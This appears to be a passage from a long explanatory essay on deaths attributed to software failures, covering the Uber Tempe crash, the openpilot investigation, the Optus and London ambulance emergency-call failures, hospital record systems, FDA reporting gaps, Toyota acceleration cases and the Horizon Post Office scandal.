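On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car recorded what its sensors detected and how its software processed it, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the last seconds in unusual detail. This timeline follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

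| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New classification: unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New classification: vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle; the system predicts it will continue along the next lane |
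| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New classification: bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle; the system predicts it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New classification: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New classification: bicycle, directly in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
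| 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds and the system starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the system never correctly predicted where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so when it classified her as either, it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, while she was walking across its path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

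Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision, and only up to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If a collision was unavoidable within that limit, the system sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

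A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these rules mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 43.2 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second), the car needed about 27 metres to stop under Uber's limit on deceleration. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even with this harder braking the car would probably still have hit her, but slowly.

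The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber's system switched off this braking whenever it drove the car, because both companies thought that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

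The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had removed the second. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

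### The Comma investigation

Comma, a small American company, sells a $999 device that owners attach to the windscreen and connect to their car's controls. It runs openpilot, a free program that steers and, on some models, controls speed, while the driver is still responsible for watching the road. On September 21, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation into the device after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. In each crash, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane.

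Two of the deaths seem to have occurred in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), matched one of the regulator's entries to a police account of a Toyota hitting an empty police car that was standing in the left lane with its lights flashing. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified. Comma warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's performance, and that the program limits how hard it brakes.

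It is not yet clear that openpilot caused any of these deaths. A device can be switched on without controlling the car, as 汽车商业评论 pointed out in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). When that article appeared on October 2, the investigation covered about 30,000 devices and was still preliminary, with no finding of a defect. Some modified versions also bypass safety limits in the official program, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), so even a proven failure in Louisiana might be FrogPilot's rather than Comma's.

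### Software failures, or failures of people and institutions?

Many investigators and manufacturers have blamed such deaths mainly on factors other than the software. In its manual, Multidata told users to verify every result independently, and Borrás wrote that the Panama overdoses "were caused by a violation" of the program's instructions. A physicist could have prevented them by checking the results with a calculator. The Lion Air crew on October 28 showed that pilots could survive a false MCAS activation. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that MCAS had made flight 302 impossible to recover. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but held that the crew could have saved the plane by following the procedures then in force. For instance, the pilots had left the engines at take-off power, which is why the hand wheel was so hard to turn.

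People who take this view can also point out that "software failure" is a convenient label for managers and regulators. In the case of the MAX, someone at Boeing chose to rely on one sensor, and the FAA certified the result. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that congressional investigators concluded the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure". They blamed Boeing's engineers, but also deception by the company and errors in government oversight.

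The opposing argument is that these systems relied on people to do things that people do unreliably. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. If the only protection against a fatal error is a bored person's constant attention, someone will eventually die, whoever the operator is. In Panama, the IAEA team doubted that the manual's instructions were clear enough to follow, and criticised the program for accepting a wrong entry and then drawing a correct-looking picture of it. Although Borrás spoke of a violation, she thought that good software would have alerted the user.

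The 737 MAX is the best test of the two views, because for four months Boeing and the FAA gave pilots new instructions but left the software unchanged. The Ethiopian crew had the directive, recognised the problem and used the right switches, and still crashed. A better-trained crew might have reduced power and survived, but the FAA had not counted on perfect crews, and its own estimate of 15 crashes implied that instructions alone would not be enough. The redesigned MCAS would have stayed off on both flights, regardless of how the pilots flew.

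Responsibility for the Tempe death is more evenly split between the operator and the software, since either an attentive operator or a better program would probably have saved Herzberg. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The case against the hospital in Panama is stronger, because checking a treatment time by hand was an ordinary precaution that needed no special skill or quick reactions.

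All three cases count as software failures under the wide definition. Classifying them this way does not excuse the people who designed, approved or supervised the software. A death in Panama, for example, can be attributed to both the program and the missing hand check.

The label affects which corrective actions people look for. In August 2001 Panama's health ministry punished 12 hospital employees, and patients and doctors complained that it was blaming individuals instead of faulty procedures, as AuntMinnie reported in *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001). Punishing staff or improving procedures at one hospital could not protect Multidata's other customers. FDA examiners who visited the company that year found that it had received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving shielding blocks, and that the newest version of the program could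 still make the same mistake. The FDA forced Multidata to warn all its users, and in 2003 an injunction stopped the company from making or distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States.

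## Deaths when records or emergency calls fail

Emergency phone networks and hospital record systems usually fail by doing nothing, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran did before the soldiers there died. Most of the other software described so far hurt people by making a machine do something. When a phone network or record system fails, a patient may die because an ambulance never sets out or a doctor never sees a test result. The illness is then the medical cause of death, and whether the software was also a cause depends on whether the missing help would have prevented the death. Such a failure can go unnoticed for hours because a call that never arrives sets off no alarm at the call center that should have answered it.

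### The Optus outage of September 2025

Australians dial 000, or Triple Zero, to reach the police, fire and ambulance services. On September 18, 2025, most Triple Zero calls failed for about 14 hours on part of the mobile network of Optus, the country's second-largest phone company. The failure affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter the traffic on a network. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the independent review Optus commissioned from business executive Kerry Schott. The sixteenth was at an exchange in Regency Park, South Australia. Engineers had already upgraded six firewalls of the same type without taking any equipment out of service, but this time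 an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and chose to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution".

That meant locking a gateway that voice calls pass through. Optus explained in a submission, described in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, that the correct process was to redirect the traffic before locking the gateway. Nokia's staff picked an outdated procedure that left out the first step, and three of their colleagues reviewed it without noticing. Nokia also rated the change as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review. Staff locked the gateway shortly after midnight, a full day before they were due to upgrade the firewall. The fullest account of the review, published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, attributes the outage to at least ten such mistakes. People had set up the software wrongly, and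 none of the mistakes was a coding error.

Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because phones soon registered with another gateway. An emergency call needs a fresh registration each time, so each phone had to work out for itself whether to try another gateway, another company's network or an older radio technology. Australian rules require phones to use any available network for Triple Zero if their own cannot carry the call, which engineers call "camping on". Of 605 attempted calls, 66 connected through other companies' networks and 84 found another route within Optus. The other 455, or 75 percent, apparently never connected. (Optus said that some of the 605 may have come from public defibrillator boxes, which can dial automatically when someone opens them.)

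Schott found it "puzzling" that camping on had worked so rarely. The same models of phone succeeded for some callers and failed for others. One possible cause is a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Other Australian networks set it to between 150 and 600 seconds, but Optus had cut its own to 10 seconds because some Google Pixel phones could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call, and a shorter setting was supposed to let phones retry sooner. If the change did make camping on less likely, as the review suspected, a fix for one fault in emergency calling made another worse. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.

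Laboratory tests with the 10-second setting gave a partial explanation. When the network rejected a call quickly, Apple phones usually tried a second address and often got through. When the network did not respond at all, they began looking for a 3G signal after 10 to 12 seconds, although Australia's phone companies had shut down their 3G networks. Some then found another company's network after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones behaved differently but could take just as long. The caller heard nothing during this time. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, Schott thought few people in an emergency would stay on a silent line for that long. Some callers may therefore have hung up before their phones finished searching.

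Optus and Nokia had several chances to notice that calls were failing. An alert went off within minutes of the lock, but Nokia's engineers attributed it to the planned work. After a second alert, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall was responsible, but nobody investigated. Staff then checked the change and did not notice that more calls were failing than before. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the losses in individual states. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services, did not notice the problem either. It told the Senate that 66 extra calls from three states over 14 hours were too few to stand out, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

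Five customers rang Optus between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m. to report that they could not reach Triple Zero. The call centre's script included a question about immediate danger, and the operators passed on none of these reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. Nokia received the instruction at 2:20 p.m. to unlock the gateway, and calls were connecting again within minutes.

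### From four deaths to two

Optus and the authorities first linked three deaths to the outage, and then a fourth. Those who died were an eight-week-old boy and a 68-year-old woman in South Australia, and two men in Perth, aged 74 and 49.

Police soon doubted that the outage had contributed to the baby's death. When his grandmother learned that he was not breathing, her first call failed, but she got through at once on another phone in the house, according to iTnews' *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death*. South Australian police said that the death did not seem to be due to a late ambulance. By December the number of deaths linked to the outage had fallen to two. Optus said this figure came from the police, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

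The remaining cases are harder to judge. Hampton reported in *Optus outage* that the woman's husband could not reach emergency services. Police described the investigation into her death as "more complex" than the one into the baby's. Both men in Perth had medical emergencies, and one reached hospital even though his call had failed. In each case, investigators must decide whether an ambulance sent at the first call would have arrived soon enough, and whether the patient would then have lived. The figure of two is a phone company's account of what police told it, and it could change again because coroners were still working on these questions in September 2026.

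After a second outage, a death was wrongly blamed on failed emergency calls. On July 8, 2026, a nationwide fault at Telstra affected more than 600 Triple Zero calls. A senator said on social media that a woman in South Australia had died because calls could not get through. Brown's *Telstra outage* reported that police found a neighbour's call to Triple Zero had connected. The calls that failed came later, when the woman was already in hospital, and police thought the family's trouble with those calls had led to the mistake.

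### The regulator and the Senate

In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications regulator, took Optus's mobile company to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two duties, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The court can impose up to A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million if all are proved. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls during a November 2023 outage. The regulator gave the recurrence of problems with emergency calls as one of its reasons for going to court.

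A Senate committee spent almost 11 months on the outage and others like it. Its final report, released in September 2026, covered eight failures since 2018, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). The committee wanted a public body to take over Telstra's role in answering calls and called for legally binding reliability standards with large penalties. It also criticised the regulator for slow reporting and weak information-gathering powers, and recommended an independent inquiry into the regulator.

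The committee's most direct answer to the failure of camping on was mandatory roaming, which would let customers make ordinary calls and send texts on another company's network when their own was down. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reported that Labor senators doubted this was the best way to improve access to Triple Zero, and that Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. Labor's doubt seems reasonable, since phones were already supposed to switch networks for emergency calls and mostly did not, and roaming would help only if they switched more reliably.

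Schott reached similar conclusions about Optus's management. Surfing Complexity objected that the review blamed engineers without asking why their decisions had made sense to them. Optus accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, but another Optus outage in 2026 blocked 46 Triple Zero calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026).

### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

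An emergency service can also lose a call after receiving it. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day, and staff recorded each one on paper and chose an ambulance themselves. On October 26 the service switched all of London to a computer system that tracked ambulances and proposed which one to send.

The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing. The official *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how crews pressed the wrong buttons on their terminals or pressed them in the wrong order, and how some radio messages did not get through. With incomplete or wrong information, the program sent ambulances that were not the nearest, or sent two to the same patient, which left fewer for everyone else. Each problem generated a warning for control room staff, and the warnings piled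 up until older ones scrolled off the screen. People who had waited too long rang again, and the system did not always recognise these as repeat calls. The inquiry found that duplicates and repeat calls accounted for most of the rise in calls on those two days. On the afternoon of October 27, staff went back to choosing ambulances partly by hand.

The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed "in a technical sense" on October 26 and 27, because it had mostly done what its designers intended, but the design was flawed. Early on November 4, a coding error caused the system to run out of memory and stop. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that took up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance and never released it. It was a quiet time of night and staff managed with paper, so the coding error did much less harm than the design.

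Lists of software disasters often give a death toll of up to 46. The inquiry's report contains no such figure and does not attribute any death to the system. Beynon-Davies noted in *Information Systems "Failure"* (1995) that newspapers at the time suggested 20 or 30 deaths, but no investigation confirmed those claims. The coroners whose view led MacKenzie to leave London out of his count did not blame late ambulances either. Someone may still have died because an ambulance was late, but there is no good basis for 46 or any other number, and a careful count should list London as a serious failure with an unknown number of deaths.

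### Hospital records in England

Hospitals depend on records much as dispatchers depend on calls. If a system hides an allergy, fails to send a referral letter or shows one patient's results under another's name, staff may not realise that anything is wrong.

In May 2024 the BBC reported that NHS hospital trusts, which run public hospitals in England, had linked problems with their computer systems to three deaths and 126 cases of serious harm. The trusts gave these figures in response to the BBC's freedom of information requests. The BBC also found that about 200,000 letters had gone unsent. NHS England, which oversees the trusts, said the trusts had misreported the deaths.

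The number of deaths is therefore disputed, and outsiders cannot settle it without the case notes. The reply does not refute the 126 cases of serious harm. Even if the trusts were wrong about these three deaths, there could have been others. The BBC could count only what trusts had recorded, so it would have missed any deaths at trusts that do not log harm from their record systems.

An inquest gives better evidence about a single patient. Emily Harkleroad, 31, died of a blood clot in the lungs in December 2022 after going to the emergency department of the University Hospital of North Durham. The coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had given her the right treatment in time. Doctors had complained that the department's new computer system made it hard to see which patients were the most urgent, and the coroner warned that this endangered other patients. Her death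 clearly passes the "but for" test for the delay, but the software's role is less certain because it depends on whether staff would have treated her sooner with a clearer screen.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame, reviewed electronic record systems in November 2025. It found that problems persisted even though investigators had made recommendations about them before. This is more worrying than the three deaths the BBC reported, whoever is right about those, because hospitals were still exposed to known risks.

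### Mortality after new ordering systems

Investigating deaths case by case misses patients who were treated slightly late and whose deaths surprised nobody. Researchers can look for these deaths by comparing mortality before and after a hospital installs a new system.

The best-known comparison comes from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which replaced paper orders for drugs and tests with a commercial computer system in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) covers children transferred there from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80 percent), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57 percent) in the five months after it. After adjusting for other differences between the patients, such as how ill they were,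 the researchers found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system.

If mortality had stayed at 2.80 percent, about 15 of the 548 children would have died instead of 36, a difference of about 21 deaths. Because the numbers are small, allowing for chance gives a wide range of roughly 8 to 33 extra deaths. The whole range is above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

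Han and colleagues also described how the system could have delayed treatment, and a delay of a few minutes can matter a great deal for a child in shock. Doctors used to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system accepted orders only after staff had registered the child on arrival. An order that had taken seconds on paper took a minute or two on the computer, which kept staff away from the bedside. At about the same time, the hospital moved drugs out of the intensive care unit and into the central pharmacy, so nurses had to wait for them.

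Two other American children's hospitals installed ordering software from the same company and had different results. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues studied intensive care patients at the Seattle hospital in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (2006). Longhurst, Parast and colleagues covered the whole hospital at Stanford in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate Associated With Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2010).

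| Study | Patients | Mortality before | Mortality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues, Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Longhurst and colleagues, Stanford | All inpatients | 1.01% (monthly average) | 0.72% (monthly average) |

The fall in Seattle was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers at Stanford estimated that the system there might have prevented 36 deaths in 18 months.

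All three studies compared mortality before and after a hospital introduced a new system, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible for the difference. In Pittsburgh, the earlier period covered a full year but the later one ran only from November to March, so winter infections could have accounted for part of the rise. The study also can't separate the effects of the software from those of moving the drugs or the disruption of introducing the system across the whole hospital in six days. At Stanford, where mortality fell, staff were working on other safety improvements during the same years, which could also have contributed.

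Researchers can deal with part of this problem by also studying hospitals that did not change their systems. *Adverse Inpatient Outcomes During the Transition to a New Electronic Health Record System* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016) compared 17 American hospitals that switched to new record systems with 399 others in the same areas. It used the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Any seasonal or regional trend should have affected both groups. Mortality within 30 days of admission did not rise more at the hospitals that switched than at the others. The patients were mostly elderly, so the result provides little evidence about critically ill children, and an average over 17 hospitals could hide a rise in deaths at one of them.

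Pittsburgh may well have been such a hospital. The rise in mortality there was large, and the researchers identified specific delays that would endanger very sick children. But other hospitals using the same company's software saw no rise, which suggests that the harm came from how Pittsburgh set up and introduced its system, and that computerised ordering does not generally raise mortality.

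## Why these deaths are hard to trace

A mortality study can show that more patients died than expected, but not which of them died because of the software. To trace a single death to a program, someone has to suspect the program and then find evidence that it failed. The patients, families and staff who might suspect it seldom have access to that evidence, and the companies that have access may have little reason to look.

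### Errors that vanish

Restarting a machine usually erases a wrong value in its memory, so investigators often can't examine it after an accident as they could a cracked axle. If the defect depends on timing, repeating the same steps may not reproduce the error, as AECL's engineers found at Tyler.

Some software failures do leave a trace. In August 2005, the pilot of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur saw warnings that the plane was both flying too fast and about to stall, and the automatic throttle made it climb 2,000 feet. According to the National Research Council, investigators found that an accelerometer had failed and that the unit using it had stored a record of the failure, but a software flaw kept the unit from rechecking the accelerometer after the power went off and on again. The investigators had more evidence than most fatal crashes leave, because they had the stored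 record, an intact aircraft and a living pilot.

A log helps only if its designers chose to record the right things. The log of a hospital drug pump may show that a nurse entered 40, but not that the screen made 40 look like 4.0. The manufacturer often holds the log, and although the NTSB can demand records like those from the Uber car in Tempe, a bereaved family would have to sue for them. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a review article in a computing journal, reports that many companies withhold even basic information about the number and severity of their products' defects. It adds that American officials record every fatal car crash, but that no government agency was responsible for recording fatal accidents related to software.

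### Illness, paperwork and blame

Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) observed in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* that the people killed by hospital errors were usually already ill, which makes the errors easy to overlook. If a pump gives too much of a drug to a man with a failing heart, his death looks like heart failure. The death certificate is unlikely to show otherwise, because doctors record the diseases or injuries that led to the death. Thomas and Thimbleby note that certificates do not mention error, including software error, as a possible cause.

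Few clinicians have the training to recognise a computer fault. Someone who finds a wrong dose on a chart will report a wrong dose, and may never ask whether a badly designed menu caused it. This may be one reason why incident databases disagree about how often computers are involved. Thomas and Thimbleby cite an American collection of 176,409 medication errors, almost 25 percent of them related to computers, and an Australian one of 42,616 incidents of all kinds, where the share was 0.2 percent. Medication errors probably do involve computers more often than falls or infections do, but probably not a hundred times more often. Reporting can also fail for simpler reasons. On January 28, 2018, Thomas and Thimbleby both tried to use the NHS website for reporting incidents, got error messages and had to give up.

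The last person to act is the easiest to blame. Once a hospital has identified the nurse who pressed the button or the physicist who traced the outline, it may see no need to look further. Thomas and Thimbleby argue that what looks like use error often has an underlying computer error, and that a hospital that sacks the clinician can fool itself into thinking "errors do not happen here".

A court can order a company to hand over its code, but many patients never sue, because they did not notice the error or did not know that anyone could have prevented it. When someone does sue, the company can usually require the experts who read its code to keep it secret, and most cases end in a settlement, often confidential. Some American suppliers of hospital record systems have also used contracts to stop customers from discussing faults openly, a practice that US rules have restricted since 2020.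 In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal JAMA how American suppliers of these systems also used contracts to make hospitals and clinicians liable for errors in the software.

### What the FDA's database misses

MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices, is the obvious place to look for deaths caused by medical software. The table shows who must report what, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

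| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA |
| Importers | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | Voluntary |
| Clinicians and patients | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

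Manufacturers have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it. The deadline is five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, MedTech Dive reported. Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of the reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), so the FDA learns of most problems from the company whose product may have caused them.

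A report belongs in the "death" category if the person filing it believes the device caused the death or may have contributed to it. The FDA warns that such a report does not show that the device was responsible, because often nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. The agency also does not know how many times people used each device, so nobody can calculate a death rate from the reports.

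Many events never reach the FDA's MAUDE database. The National Research Council cites a 1986 General Accounting Office study of more than 1,000 device failures. Nine percent had caused an injury and 37 percent could have caused death or serious injury, yet only 1 percent had been reported to the FDA. Reporting has probably improved since 1990, when Congress first required hospitals to report deaths, but it is unclear by how much. The FDA still lists under-reporting first among the reasons MAUDE can't be used to work out how often an event happens.

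Other reports arrive late. Researchers writing in The BMJ in 2025 examined 4,432,548 manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million as late, but that includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, and two thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The late reports included 1,004 of the 13,587 reported deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports.

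Some deaths are filed in the database under another category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) describes a search of reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". About 139,000 reports contained such terms, but the reporter had filed them as an injury, a malfunction or something else. After reading a sample of 1,000, the researchers estimated that the patient had died in 23 percent of these reports, or about 31,552. Another 151,145 reports were filed as deaths, so about 17 percent of all the deaths were in the wrong category. Death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. Misfiling can also inflate a count. NHS England said this had happened with the three deaths that English hospitals reported to the BBC.

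Even a prompt and correctly filed report may not mention software, because a nurse can see that a pump ran too fast but not why. The FDA asks reporters to choose codes for what went wrong, but only one of the 27 main categories in the coding scheme that *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* applies to MAUDE is for software. Searching by product does not help much either. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about software-only products among the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019. Those 215 exclude reports about software inside pumps, pacemakers and radiotherapy machines.

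### Toyota's accelerators

Between 2000 and 2010, drivers and families sent NHTSA complaints alleging that 89 people had died in Toyotas that accelerated when the driver did not want them to. Some of the crashes had mechanical causes. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Toyota-made Lexus after a floor mat trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals. But in these cars a computer read the pedal's position and opened the throttle, and some people suspected that the computer was also at fault.

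NHTSA asked NASA to investigate, and NASA's engineers spent ten months on the problem, concentrating on the 2005 Camry. They searched about 280,000 lines of code with automated tools and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference. To match the complaints, a fault had to open the throttle wide and leave no error code. The engineers found no such fault in the software. In one car's pedal they found a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, which had caused a short circuit, but it would have taken two faults of a particular kind to open the throttle wide without a warning.

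NASA reported in February 2011 that it had found no proof of a defect in Toyota's electronics. It cautioned that this did not clear the system, because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove that such complex electronics and software had no errors. Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, went further than NASA had, announcing that "the verdict is in" and that Toyota's electronics had not caused the high-speed incidents.

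Suppose that a program fails on average once in every 1,000 tries. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops to 1 percent after about 4,600 tests. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* accordingly says that it takes about 5,000 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, showing that a car's throttle fails less than once in a million hours would take about 4.6 million hours of driving without a failure, or more than 500 years in a single car. Yet if a million people each drove for an hour a day, a fault that occurred once in a million hours would happen about once a day.

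NASA's engineers ran tests and read the code, but their analysis relied partly on what Toyota told them. In October 2013, a jury in Oklahoma heard that some of that information was wrong. Jean Bookout had been driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified as an expert for the plaintiffs after his team had spent many months reading Toyota's code in a guarded room. He said that Toyota had told NASA the main chip's memory had built-in error correction, and that the 2005 Camry's did not.

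He described how the throttle could get stuck. The engine computer ran a couple of dozen tasks, and one of them both calculated the throttle angle and handled several safety checks. If a single bit in the wrong part of memory changed, that task could stop while the others continued, and the throttle would stay where it was. A separate timer was supposed to restart the computer after a failure, but it would not detect that this one task had stopped. A driver who was already braking might have to take her foot completely off the brake before another safety check cut the engine's power, which few people would do in a runaway car. Switching the engine off and on would restart the task and leave no record of the failure.

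The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The company settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and Barr's full report on the code is still confidential.

Barr showed that the fault was possible, but nobody could show that it had occurred in Bookout's car, and the jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. When NHTSA examined crash recorders from 58 crashes that drivers had blamed on unintended acceleration, 35 showed no braking, which suggests that many of the drivers had hit the wrong pedal. Barr objected that the recorder got its information from the same engine computer, so a failure there could make the record false. That could be true in any single case, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the 35. The evidence supports the view that Toyota's software was unsafe, but not any particular estimate of how many deaths it caused.

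### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Bookout's lawyers had to persuade a jury that the software had probably failed. English criminal courts start by assuming that a computer worked correctly, which had disastrous results for people who ran local post offices.

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Defects sometimes made that figure too high, so money seemed to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. Either many more subpostmasters had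 started stealing or something was wrong with the accounts, but each court saw only the case in front of it. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

Until 1999, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The repeal of that rule in effect reversed the burden of proof, as Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the Expert Witness Institute says, the prosecution has to prove that it was not.

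This requirement is light in principle, but it was hard for subpostmasters to meet because they could see only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors. To get those records, they needed a reason to doubt the system, and the best reasons were in the records themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives the example of Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon data but had not received most of it. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

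Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue that presuming computers work correctly undermines the presumption of innocence. The presumption about computers does spare courts a technical inquiry into every till receipt and phone record, and an article for the Bar Council acknowledges that it speeds up litigation. This helps when nobody seriously doubts the computer. But Mayer Brown points out that civil courts dropped their version of the old safeguard in 1995 without adopting a presumption in its place, so it is hard to see why criminal courts need one.

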